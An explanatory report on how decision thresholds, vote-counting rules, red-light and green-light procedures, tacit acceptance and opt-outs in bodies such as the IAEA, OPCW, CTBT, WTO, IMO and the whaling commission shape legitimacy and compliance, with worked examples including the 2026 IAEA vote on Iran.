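# Voting Rules in International Technical Oversight Bodies and Their Effect on Legitimacy and Compliance

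## What a decision threshold is, and how its effect can be judged

International technical oversight bodies are organisations through which governments jointly inspect hazardous activities, test products or set technical rules. Staff specialists do the technical work, and councils of member governments decide what to do about the results. Governments rarely all want the same thing, so every council needs a rule on how much agreement is enough. That rule sets the decision threshold, which is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass.

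A low threshold allows a body to act while some of its members object, whereas a high one makes it act less often but with the support of more governments. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, surveyed the main voting systems and found all of them controversial. They attribute this less to the great powers than to the difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects its members' legitimate interests. A further question is whether the governments that lost the vote, or the state that has to change its behaviour, accept and obey a contested decision less than they would one that nobody opposed.

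Two inspection bodies will serve as examples. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. All member states meet once a year in a General Conference, and a 35-member Board of Governors handles safeguards disputes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Its inspectors verify what states declare about chemical weapons and visit industrial plants that handle chemicals of concern. The OPCW also has a conference of all members and a smaller Executive Council of 41.

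States have long disagreed about who gets a seat on the smaller organ. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the dispute to the drafting of the IAEA's Statute, when Denmark warned that reserved seats for producers of nuclear material could create "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Because the Board has only 35 members, its votes measure agreement among those governments and not among the whole membership. A state can resent the Board's make-up without objecting to how it counts votes.

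### The thresholds in use

A simple majority, which is more than half of the votes, is the ordinary rule on the IAEA Board. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, a tied proposal fails, and a few matters, including the budget and the appointment of the Director General, need a two-thirds majority. Any threshold higher than a simple majority is called a supermajority, and the two common ones are two-thirds and three-quarters.

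Unanimity requires every member to vote yes, so even an abstention defeats the proposal. Consensus requires only that no member formally objects. The body adopts the decision without a vote, and a government that dislikes the text can let it through by keeping quiet. Both rules give each member a veto, the power to stop a decision alone. Some bodies reserve the veto for a few members, as the UN Security Council does for its five permanent ones.

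States considered the Arms Trade Treaty, an agreement on the international trade in conventional weapons, under two of these rules within days. According to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, the negotiating conference of March 2013 had to adopt the text by consensus, so objections from Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked it. Some delegations argued unsuccessfully that the support of an overwhelming majority amounted to consensus. The sponsors then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where three objectors could not block it, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

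Under a supermajority rule, it takes a group to do what each of those three did. The smallest group that can stop a decision is called the blocking minority. If a body has N members and a proposal needs a fixed number k of yes votes, then N − k + 1 members can block it by withholding their votes. If a 35-member board requires yes votes from two-thirds of its members, k is 24 and the blocking minority is 12.

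A threshold's effect also depends on whether votes are needed to approve a measure or to block it. Most votes on inspections follow a green-light rule, under which a measure goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. Under a red-light rule, it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. The OPCW uses a red-light rule for challenge inspections, which one member demands on the territory of another. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, stopping such an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of 41 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to stop it. Under a green-light rule with the same threshold, those 11 could prevent the inspection by declining to approve it.

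### What the fraction is a fraction of

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. The meeting was closed, but diplomats gave the Associated Press the tally, published in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Twenty-three members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. Eight abstained, and one did not vote because it was behind on its payments to the agency.

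How much support is that? The Board counts only members "present and voting", and under its rules this means governors who cast a valid yes or no. Abstentions and absences drop out. United Nations rules for the committees of the General Assembly contain the same definition. On this count 26 governments voted and 23 of them, or 88%, said yes. Measured against all 35 members, the same 23 votes come to 66%, just short of two-thirds. The resolution needed only a simple majority of those voting and passed with ease. Other rules would have treated it differently:

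| Rule | Yes votes needed | Outcome with 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those present and voting (26) | 14 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of those present and voting (26) | 18 | Passes |
| Simple majority of all members (35) | 18 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of members entitled to vote (34) | 23 | Passes with none to spare |
| Two-thirds of all members (35) | 24 | Fails |

The last two rows differ only in whether the denominator includes one member that has fallen behind on its contributions. Under the Statute of the IAEA, a member that owes two years' contributions or more loses its vote. If the denominator excludes that member, 23 votes are enough. If it includes the member, 23 votes are one too few, and the member's missing vote has the same effect as a no vote from China.

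The effect of an abstention also depends on how the threshold is defined. If all eight abstainers had voted no, two-thirds of those voting would have been 23 out of 34, and the resolution would still have passed. Under a rule of two-thirds of all members, it fails even though the abstainers did not oppose it. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a firmer Western line at the OPCW, complains that frequent abstainers make the two-thirds threshold harder to reach in the Executive Council. It counts 38 OPCW member states as frequent abstainers. The complaint makes sense if the threshold is two-thirds of all 41 seats, since 28 yes votes are then necessary however many members abstain.

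The Iran resolution might still have passed under a stricter rule, because governments vote with the rule in mind. An abstention on the Board does not hurt the sponsors' chances, so a government that wants to avoid offending anyone can easily abstain. Had the sponsors needed 24 votes, they would presumably have sought the last one by softening the text or pressing an abstainer. The recount shows how much the rule matters if the votes stay the same, but they would not have.

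Governments that lose a vote do notice whether support is measured against votes cast or total membership. In June 2018 the OPCW's conference of all members decided, by 82 votes to 24, that the organisation should identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. That was 77% of those voting, above the two-thirds that the Convention requires. Orakhelashvili (2020) recounts in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision. The figure is correct, but 87 of the 111 had abstained or stayed away, and the Convention does not count abstentions or absences.

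Russia's other objection was that the conference had no power to take on this task, whatever the majority. Orakhelashvili, who largely agrees, cites the International Court of Justice for the principle that a correct vote and a lawful use of power are separate issues. If he is right about the law, a higher threshold would not have given the conference that power.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and compliance

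Complaints of this kind are about legitimacy, the belief among those subject to a body that it has the right to decide. Acceptance is narrower and means that a government recognises a particular decision as valid, whether or not it acts on it. Compliance is behaviour that matches what a decision or rule requires. The three can change independently, so they do not form a single scale from defiance to obedience.

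After the September vote, for example, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and said that it ruined confidence in the agency's independence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that Iran, Russia and China had already declared that the move had no legal basis. Iran thus refused to accept the decision and also attacked the agency's legitimacy. Yet Najafi insisted that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and merely could not perform them under military attack.

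Iran rejects the Board's resolution but still carries out part of the safeguards agreement that the resolution is meant to enforce. Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, it has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites but occasionally let them into undamaged ones such as the Bushehr power reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a later joint statement, carried by the Hezbollah-affiliated broadcaster Al-Manar in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, the three governments said that Iran had authorised every inspection scheduled at Bushehr in 2026. Iran's opinion of the Board is presumably the same at Bushehr as at the bombed sites, so that opinion alone cannot explain why it admits inspectors to one and not the others.

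A member can also fail to comply while accepting the agency's authority. The member that lost its vote in September had failed to pay what it owed, but it may still accept the agency's right to bill it. The Statute allows the General Conference to restore a vote if the member failed to pay because of conditions beyond its control.

This makes the effect of voting rules hard to measure. Legitimacy is a belief, and outsiders mostly see public statements, which governments make for an audience. Compliance is easier to observe but can have causes unrelated to the body. For example, a state that never wanted chemical weapons obeys the ban on them without effort. In 2018, Ecuador argued that the OPCW should take decisions of that kind by consensus, to give them as much legitimacy as possible. That was a claim about belief, and it does not follow that states would have cooperated more with the investigators.

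An outvoted state, in the strict sense, is one that voted against a decision that binds or addresses it. Iran has to comply with the September resolution, but it was not among the three states that voted no. Russia and China were, but the resolution requires nothing of them at their own nuclear sites. This split between the governments that lose a vote and the government that has to comply can easily happen wherever a small board decides about a large membership.

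### The selection problem

Comparing how well states obey voted decisions and consensus decisions is not a fair test of whether outvoting does harm, because of the selection problem. Bodies mostly call a vote when they have already failed to agree, so the states on the losing side differ from the others even before the vote.

Some bodies' procedures require members to seek consensus before they vote. *CWC Treaty Article 08*, the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the OPCW's organs, allows the conference to vote on a matter of substance only after a final 24 hours of trying for consensus. The UN conference that negotiated the law of the sea had a stricter rule. According to an article from the United Nations (2014), it could vote on substance only after two-thirds of the representatives voting had determined that all efforts at agreement were exhausted. Under such rules, the fact that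 a vote took place is close to proof that members were deadlocked.

The deadlocks also cluster around particular subjects. *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (Rauf, 2024) lists Iran, Syria, North Korea and nuclear propulsion for naval vessels among the subjects that divided the Board at the time. Few governments would expect easy compliance on any of these under any voting rule.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose a body makes 100 demands on states in a year. Eighty are routine and adopted by consensus, and states obey 95% of them. Twenty are contentious and pass only by vote, and states obey half. Suppose also that states would have obeyed half of the contentious demands however the body had adopted them. An observer who compares the two groups may well conclude that voting lowers compliance by 45 percentage points, even though it has no effect in this example.

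The Board voted in September 2026 because Iran had shut inspectors out of the bombed sites more than a year earlier, so the vote did not cause the initial lockout. The two countries that bombed those sites were still at war with Iran when the Board met. If inspectors are still locked out in 2027, that will be very weak evidence of the effect of the 23 to 3 vote.

The bias probably makes voting look worse than it is, though it could also make voting look better. Sponsors who expect open defiance may not put a demand to a vote at all, and the hard cases that do reach a vote would then be the more promising ones.

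A fair test would compare similar decisions and similar states, with and without a vote. For example, two rules might ask for the same kind of report from the same kind of chemical plant at about the same cost, one adopted by consensus and the other by a vote over the objections of a dozen governments. The test needs figures from before and after each decision. Suppose the objectors filed 70% of their reports on time before the vote and 60% afterwards, while comparable states under the consensus rule went from 90% to 88%. The final gap is 28 points, but 20 of those points were there before the decisions, so only the remaining 8 could be an effect of the vote.

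Even those 8 points are open to doubt, because a government that votes no may know something about its costs that outsiders cannot see, and it might have filed late under a consensus rule too. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by assigning the voting rule at random, but then they are studying people instead of states. With real organisations, they have to look for cases they did not arrange, such as a body that changed its threshold while its membership and subject stayed much the same.

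The threshold also determines which decisions are adopted, an effect that a comparison of adopted decisions misses. If the invented body moved to strict consensus, its twenty contentious demands would fail, so states could not disobey them. Its compliance rate would rise from 86% to 95%, but the number of demands that states obeyed would fall from 86 to 76.

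## What the treaties prescribe

Governments accepted majority voting in technical bodies earlier than in political ones. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, traces the practice to the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. These unions had narrow powers, so governments were willing to give up their vetoes, and the experts they sent minded losing a vote less than diplomats did. The note also cites a count of 266 organisations from the period after the Second World War. About 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others.

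Such a count is crude, because one organisation may use different voting thresholds for different organs and questions. The treaty articles also specify what happens if governments abstain or do nothing, and whether a government that loses a vote can exempt itself from the decision. These details can matter more than the fraction of votes required.

### Ordinary decisions in Vienna and The Hague

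Under Article VI.E of the IAEA's Statute, the Board decides most questions by a simple majority but needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget. If 30 governors vote, 16 of them can find that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, but approving the budget takes 20.

These priorities make more sense to the governments that pay most of the agency's costs than to a government under investigation, which might find them odd. The agency divides its costs on a scale modelled on that of the United Nations, so a few rich members pay much of the budget. Without a stricter voting rule, a bare majority could spend their money over their objections. Forethought observes that the strictest rules in international organisations usually concern money, security or amendments to the founding treaty. The IAEA's Statute fits that pattern on money and amendments, but leaves the Board's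 most serious security decisions to a simple majority.

The Board can change this without amending the Statute. Article VI.E allows it to add questions to the two-thirds list by simple majority. For example, the two-thirds rule for appointing a Director General is in the Board's own rules, not in the Statute. Eighteen of the 35 governors could therefore raise the threshold for safeguards resolutions, and presumably 18 could later lower it again.

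The Statute requires two-thirds of the Board, or 24 governors, to be present for a valid meeting, but a resolution can pass with the support of far fewer. Governors who abstain count towards the quorum but not in the vote, so if 24 attend and 14 abstain, a resolution can pass by 6 votes to 4.

The OPCW uses two-thirds majorities much more widely. Under Article VIII, paragraph 18 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all members decides procedural questions by a simple majority. It decides matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting if a 24-hour search for consensus fails. When members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, they must treat it as one unless two-thirds vote otherwise, so a simple majority cannot avoid the higher threshold by calling the question procedural.

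According to The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021), the 24 hours run from the moment a member requests a vote on a proposal. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that the session on Syria ran from the morning of 26 June to the evening of 27 June 2018. Delegates can consult their capitals and exchange drafts in a day, but they can hardly settle a dispute that has run for years.

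Article VIII, paragraph 29, sets the Executive Council's threshold at two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, and does not require the Council to wait a day or seek consensus before voting. An abstention in the Council has the same effect as a no vote, whereas Rule 71 of the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) excludes abstentions from the conference's count.

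The difference is large even though both organs use the same fraction. The 82 governments that carried the June 2018 decision made up 42% of the OPCW's members. In the Council, a proposal with 42% support would get 17 votes and fall 11 short. A group that cannot pass a proposal in the Council may therefore do better in the conference if enough uncommitted governments abstain or do not attend.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, contains almost the same arrangement. Under Article II, paragraph 22, its conference decides after the 24-hour delay by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Under paragraph 36, its 51-member Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 34 votes. However, moving a state from the regional group the treaty assigned it to into another requires consensus, so any member can veto the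 move. Because Council seats are divided among the regional groups, the negotiators protected the allocation of seats more strongly than any ordinary Council decision.

### Starting and stopping an inspection

Most inspections need no vote. For the arrangements it covers, Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need for their checks, and the Board does not vote before a routine visit to a reactor. Voting rules matter for the unusual inspections that one government demands because it suspects another of cheating. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both allow such demands, but the first has a red-light rule, under which the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it, while the second has a green-light rule, which requires a vote to approve it.

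Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure for challenge inspections. A government that wants one sends its request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information, and preparations begin at once. The state to be inspected must receive notice of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.

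Meanwhile, under paragraph 17, the Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention, and only with the votes of 31 of its 41 members. Under paragraph 16, its deliberations must not delay the inspectors.

The requesting and inspected states may not take part in this decision, which helps the requester. The threshold is a share of all members, so stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes even if both states sit on the Council and only 39 members can vote. The inspection then goes ahead if nine members decline to vote to stop it, instead of the usual eleven.

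Under the test ban treaty, a request also goes to the Council and the Director-General, and the staff prepare the inspection, but it cannot begin until the Council approves it. Article IV, paragraph 46, gives the Council 96 hours to decide and requires at least 30 yes votes out of 51, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or being absent. The Council needs 34 votes for ordinary decisions on substance, and a simple majority would be 26. The negotiators had considered 26 for inspections but raised the number late in the talks at China's insistence.

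Suppose a council of 51 divides on an inspection request, with 20 members in favour, 15 against and 16 abstaining. Under the test ban rule, the request fails because it is ten votes short of the required 30. Under the chemical weapons rule, stopping the inspection would take 39 votes, so the 15 opponents would need all 16 abstaining members and eight of the supporters to join them.

The outcome depends on the 16 members who did nothing, which matters a good deal in bodies where many governments prefer not to offend either side. A suspected state will find it harder to get 31 governments to vote publicly against an inspection than to persuade 22 to do nothing.

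A red-light rule makes it easier to harass a rival with groundless inspection requests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this mostly after the inspection. Paragraph 22 of Article IX requires the Council to consider whether the requesting state abused its right, and paragraph 23 allows it to consider charging that state part of the cost. The inspected state may also protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the Convention. A green-light rule screens out weak requests before inspectors travel, but it will also screen out well-founded requests against states with many allies.

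The test ban treaty uses different voting rules for different decisions about an inspection. The inspection team must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the Council approving the inspection. Under paragraph 47 of Article IV, the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, or 26, votes within 72 hours to end it. If the team wants to drill for radioactive samples, paragraph 48 requires 26 yes votes. A government that failed to prevent an inspection at the start would therefore need 26 votes to end it, but could still block drilling, the most intrusive step, by keeping the yes votes below 26.

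Neither rule has been tested. The test ban treaty is not in force because Article XIV requires ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors when the negotiators drew up the list. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The treaty's 51-seat Executive Council therefore does not exist yet.

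No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. One explanation is that a red-light rule moves the political burden from the Council to the requester. Under the test ban rule, 30 governments would share responsibility for sending inspectors. A government that demands a challenge inspection acts alone, has to provide the information behind its suspicion, and will look foolish or malicious if the inspectors find nothing. It may also expect the other government to demand an inspection in return.

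The absence of requests could also mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, or that governments prefer quieter ways of raising their suspicions. Article IX provides several, including a request for clarification that the other state must answer within ten days. Without a single case, nobody can tell these explanations apart or know whether a state would admit inspectors more readily if 30 governments had voted to send them than if 11 had declined to stop them.

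### Findings and consequences

Inspectors report suspicious findings but do not vote on them. A political organ votes on what should follow. The treaty texts divide these roles less clearly than one might expect, particularly in the case of the IAEA.

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance" with the undertakings it covers. They report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". In practice, the staff can report that a sample contains uranium the state has not explained, but a formal finding with consequences requires a Board vote.

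One of those consequences is automatic on paper, because under the same article the Board "shall" report non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. A vote on whether a breach occurred is therefore also a vote on whether to refer the case to the UN. Governors who accept the inspectors' facts but oppose a referral have a reason to avoid the word "non-compliance", so a close vote, or no vote at all, does not prove that governors doubt the evidence.

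The Chemical Weapons Convention separates the two stages more clearly. After a challenge inspection, the final report must contain the facts and an assessment of how far the inspected state cooperated. The Director-General sends it to every member state, so a majority in the Council cannot withhold it. The Council then considers whether a breach occurred. The inspected state may take part in this review. Article IX bars that state from voting on whether to stop the inspection, but contains no similar ban on voting in the review.

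If the Council concludes that action is necessary, it can set the state a deadline, inform the other members or make recommendations to the conference. In especially grave and urgent cases it must take the matter directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* explains that the conference can suspend the rights of a state in breach if the Council recommends it. This is the strongest measure within the OPCW itself, and it requires 28 of 41 votes in the Council and then two-thirds of those voting in the conference. Syria's case went through these stages between April 2020, when investigators reported, and April 2021, when the conference voted.

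Article VIII, paragraph 2, forbids the OPCW to deprive a state of its membership. The IAEA's General Conference may suspend the rights and privileges of a member that persistently violates its obligations, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Neither organisation can enter a building by force. A vote can authorise inspectors to request access or increase the consequences of refusing it, but the state must still let them in.

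The division of labour only partly protects the experts from politics. Both treaties forbid staff to take instructions from governments and forbid governments to try to influence staff. But the organs that vote on the experts' reports also control their budget and appoint their chief. Article VII.B of the IAEA's Statute places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. Governments also decide what inspectors may investigate. Until the June 2018 vote, OPCW investigators could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who.

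The split allows an outvoted or accused state either to dispute the laboratory results or to accept them and object to what the majority concluded from them. A higher voting threshold might answer a complaint about a narrow political majority, but it would not improve a contested soil sample.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes furthest in taking the decision away from the political organ. Its procedure follows a similar sequence, although it does not involve inspections. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a small panel of experts examines the case, and a body representing all members adopts the panel's report. Under the trade system that preceded the WTO, adoption required consensus, so the losing country could block the report. The WTO's founders reversed this rule in 1994. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, members adopt the report within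 60 days unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus not to adopt it.

This is a red-light rule with the highest possible threshold. A single member can ensure that the report is adopted, and the winner of the case will always want it to be. Political approval became almost automatic, and losing governments could no longer hope to block a report by lobbying.

Losing governments found another way to block reports, however, because appointments to the WTO's appeal court still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the court had too few judges to hear appeals. Since members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, a losing government could now prevent adoption by appealing to a court that was unable to sit.

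### Silence as consent

Inaction also matters when a treaty is amended. Ordinarily, an amendment binds states only after enough of them have formally accepted it, which may require a vote in each national parliament. A government that opposes the amendment can therefore do nothing, with much the same effect as arguing against it.

Article XVIII.C of the IAEA Statute requires two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference to approve an amendment, and then two-thirds of all members to accept it. In 1999 the conference approved an enlargement of the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the IAEA still lists the change as not in force. The agency also notes that the number of acceptances required keeps growing. Every three new members raise it by two.

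Shipping had the same difficulty on a larger scale. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, administers dozens of technical conventions whose details need frequent revision. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, amendments needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and no amendment adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force. The IMO's newer conventions therefore use tacit acceptance, under which an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object beforehand.

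MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, sets out this procedure in Article 16 for amending its annexes, which contain the detailed standards. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting at a meeting of the responsible IMO committee must first adopt the amendment. They also set a period for objections, which must last at least ten months. The amendment fails if at least one-third of all parties object in that time, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ship size. Otherwise it enters into force six months after that period ends.

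The minimum is thus sixteen months from adoption to entry into force, and the IMO works to that timetable. National Law Review (2026) reports that a committee session ending on 1 May 2026 adopted stricter limits on exhaust gases from ships in the North-East Atlantic, with entry into force on 1 September 2027. The period for objections ends six months earlier, on 1 March 2027, and the limits become law if no government acts before then.

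A large defeated minority may find it easy to gather enough objections to stop an amendment at this stage, but a minority of five has no chance unless those five have very large fleets. Suppose an annex has 99 parties, 90 of them vote, and the amendment passes by 60 votes to 30. If all 30 opponents object, they need three more objections to reach the required 33. These could come from the nine parties that did not vote, or from parties that voted yes and have since reconsidered.

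Shipowners register much of the world's fleet in a few countries, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for well over a third of all tonnage. Under the tonnage test, a handful of these countries could in principle block an amendment that more than a hundred governments support. The test adds an element of weighted voting to a system of one state, one vote. It favours the countries where ships are registered, which are not necessarily the ones whose coasts the pollution reaches.

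Tacit acceptance makes amendments faster, but it also raises the stakes of the IMO vote. Under explicit acceptance, a government that opposed an amendment could let it pass and quietly fail to ratify it, whereas under MARPOL it has to defeat it in the vote, organise objections or opt out. The United States and several oil producers have so far preferred to prevent the vote in the dispute over a net-zero plan for shipping emissions, which the committee was due to adopt in October 2025.

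The OPCW has a more cautious version for technical changes to the Convention's annexes, such as additions to its lists of chemicals. Under Article XV, a change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect without a meeting of the conference if no member objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference, which can still adopt it under the usual two-thirds rule.

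### The right to opt out

A government that loses a vote may care more about being exempt from the decision than about stopping it. MARPOL also allows exemptions. Before an amendment to an annex enters into force, a party can declare that it does not accept the amendment or that the amendment will need its express approval. The new standard then applies to the other parties.

The exemption may be of little practical use to a country whose fleet trades worldwide. Article 16 treats a party that has declined an amendment as a non-party for the purpose of that amendment, and Article 5 requires port states to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than other ships. An exempt country's tankers are therefore still held to the new standard when they call at the ports of countries that accepted it.

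Whaling is different, because a whaling ship can operate on the high seas and sell its catch at home. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits in the Schedule, an annex to its 1946 convention, and can amend it by a three-quarters majority of those voting. Under Article V, an amendment takes effect after 90 days, but any government that objects within that time is exempt until it withdraws its objection.

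The first objection also gives all other members another 90 days to file their own. The extension protects governments that would accept a limit only if their competitors did. It also lets objections spread, because each one gives the remaining whaling countries a stronger commercial reason to object. A rule adopted by a three-quarters vote can therefore bind every member except the governments whose behaviour it was meant to change.

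Newer fisheries treaties have tried to close this gap without taking away the right to object. The 2009 convention on South Pacific high seas fishing lets members decide by a three-quarters majority of those voting yes or no if efforts at consensus fail. Under Article 17, a member then has 60 days to object, but only on the ground that the decision discriminates against it without justification or conflicts with the convention or other international law. An objecting member must also adopt alternative measures with an equivalent effect, and a review panel examines the objection.

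Opt-outs make it hard to compare compliance across bodies, because a body with generous opt-outs can report better compliance than a stricter one without achieving more. Suppose ten countries fish the same stock and the commission votes eight to two to halve the catch. If the two dissenters opt out and fish as before while the other eight keep to the limit, all ten comply with the rules that bind them. Under a treaty with no opt-out, the same conduct would produce a compliance rate of 80%. In either case, the stock may collapse if the two dissenters take 60% of the catch.

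They also give a government that loses a vote less reason to call the decision illegitimate or leave the organisation, because it can exempt itself within 90 days. This may be why states tolerate voting on catch limits that hurt them. But a right to opt out would make no sense for challenge inspections, since a state hiding chemical weapons would use it to avoid being inspected.

In the inspection regimes, a state that cannot accept a decision can only refuse to cooperate or withdraw from the treaty. Under the IAEA's Statute, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds have accepted it, and Article XVIII.D explicitly permits a member unwilling to accept it to leave.

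### The main rules compared

All figures assume full membership, and "none" in the last column means that the treaty provides no exemption from that particular decision.

| Body | Decision | Threshold | Way of counting | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Most questions, including non-compliance | More than half | Present and voting | None |
| IAEA Board | Amount of the budget | Two-thirds | Present and voting | None |
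| IAEA members | Amending the Statute | Two-thirds to approve, then two-thirds to accept | Present and voting, then all members | None, but a member may withdraw |
| OPCW conference | Matters of substance, after a 24-hour delay | Two-thirds | Present and voting | None |
| OPCW Executive Council | Matters of substance | Two-thirds (28 of 41) | All members | None |
| OPCW Executive Council | Stopping a challenge inspection within 12 hours | Three-quarters (31 of 41) | All members, though the two states concerned cannot vote | None |
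| Test ban Executive Council (treaty not in force) | Approving an on-site inspection | 30 of 51 | Yes votes only | None |
| Test ban Executive Council (treaty not in force) | Ending an inspection after the progress report | More than half (26 of 51) | All members | None |
| WTO members | Rejecting a panel report | Consensus | Any member present can prevent rejection | None |
| MARPOL parties | Adopting an amendment to an annex | Two-thirds | Present and voting | Yes, by declaration before entry into force |
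| MARPOL parties | Stopping an adopted amendment | One-third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Formal objections | Does not apply |
| International Whaling Commission | Amending catch limits | Three-quarters | Members voting | Yes, by objection within 90 days, or longer if another member objects |
| South Pacific fisheries commission | Conservation measures, if consensus fails | Three-quarters | Yes and no votes | Yes, within 60 days, on limited grounds and with equivalent measures |

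## How consensus works where a vote is possible

Many international bodies have a voting rule that they seldom use. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly decide by simple majority, or by two-thirds on important questions, and does not mention consensus. Yet the Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton 2010). The OPCW worked similarly until its members became divided over Syria. In such bodies, the voting threshold matters mainly because governments know what will happen if they fail to agree.

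### Counting the rules

Forethought cites a count of voting rules in 266 organisations, which comes from a dataset that Lockwood Payton later compiled with Daniel Blake. The dataset covers bodies that governments founded between 1944 and 2005. For each body, they recorded only the rule its founders chose for ordinary business in the highest organ. For the IAEA, that organ would be the General Conference, not the Board that voted on Iran. Blake and Lockwood Payton also put consensus and unanimity into one category.

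Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, an unpublished draft, separates the two. She started from the 2012 edition of a yearbook of international organisations, found 243 intergovernmental bodies that fitted her definition, and was able to code 219 of them. Of those founded between 1945 and 1989, 27.2% used consensus as their main way of deciding. Of those founded between 1990 and 2012, 60% did. Two of her decades show the change:

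| Main rule | Founded in the 1960s (35 bodies) | Founded in the 2000s (43 bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 34% | 19% |
| Supermajority | 23% | 19% |
| Unanimity | 9% | 7% |
| Consensus | 34% | 63% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because Gould could code a body under both consensus and a voting rule. Consensus was most common in peace and security organisations, at 64%, and least common in banks, most of which use weighted majorities.

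Blake and Lockwood Payton found that unanimity was gaining ground on majority voting. In Gould's data, unanimity remains the rarest rule and consensus accounts for the growth. The two samples share only 90 organisations, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases. But the distinction between unanimity and consensus still matters when judging whether states agreed to a decision, because a consensus can include governments that merely kept quiet.

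The word "consensus" also covers quite different rules. Gould found that the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation treats it as the absence of any objection that a member presents as an obstacle to the decision, so a single member can block it. Under the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, members can reach consensus on most matters of substance even if two of them object.

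A third study, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), asked about 1,000 delegates from about 50 international organisations to rate their own organisation. According to Forethought's summary, delegates saw organisations with consensus rules as worse at solving problems. They saw organisations as more legitimate if they were regional, gave access to groups other than governments, or had a culture of deliberation. The absence of consensus rules from that list counts slightly against the view that consensus makes a body legitimate, although the delegates were judging whole organisations, not decisions that had gone against them. A diplomat's opinion may also differ from that of the ministry that has to carry out the decision.

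### Where the claim about compliance comes from

None of these studies measured whether states complied. Forethought nonetheless lists "high compliance" as a strength of unanimity and "lower compliance" as a weakness of weighted voting. It places both under the heading of theory, and presumably took them from the Blake and Lockwood Payton table it reproduces.

That table rests on reasoning about incentives. A government with a veto would have blocked any decision it did not mean to carry out, so everybody is willing to obey the decisions that pass. A government with few votes has little reason to obey decisions it could not influence. The argument about vetoes draws on a formal model of why states choose unanimity. The two researchers also quote Zamora (1980), who wrote in *Voting in International Economic Organizations* that the way organisations make decisions "will have a direct and immediate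 effect on the members' observance of them".

Zamora states this as a premise in his introduction, and Forethought describes his article as non-quantitative. He also used it for a different purpose. According to Gould, he thought developing countries were wrong to demand more votes in economic organisations, because decisions that did not reflect the existing distribution of power would be ignored. On that view, weighted voting should improve compliance, at least among the states whose compliance matters most. Blake and Lockwood Payton, however, give weighted voting their lowest rating for compliance. The claim thus goes back to two partly contradictory arguments, neither of which includes compliance figures.

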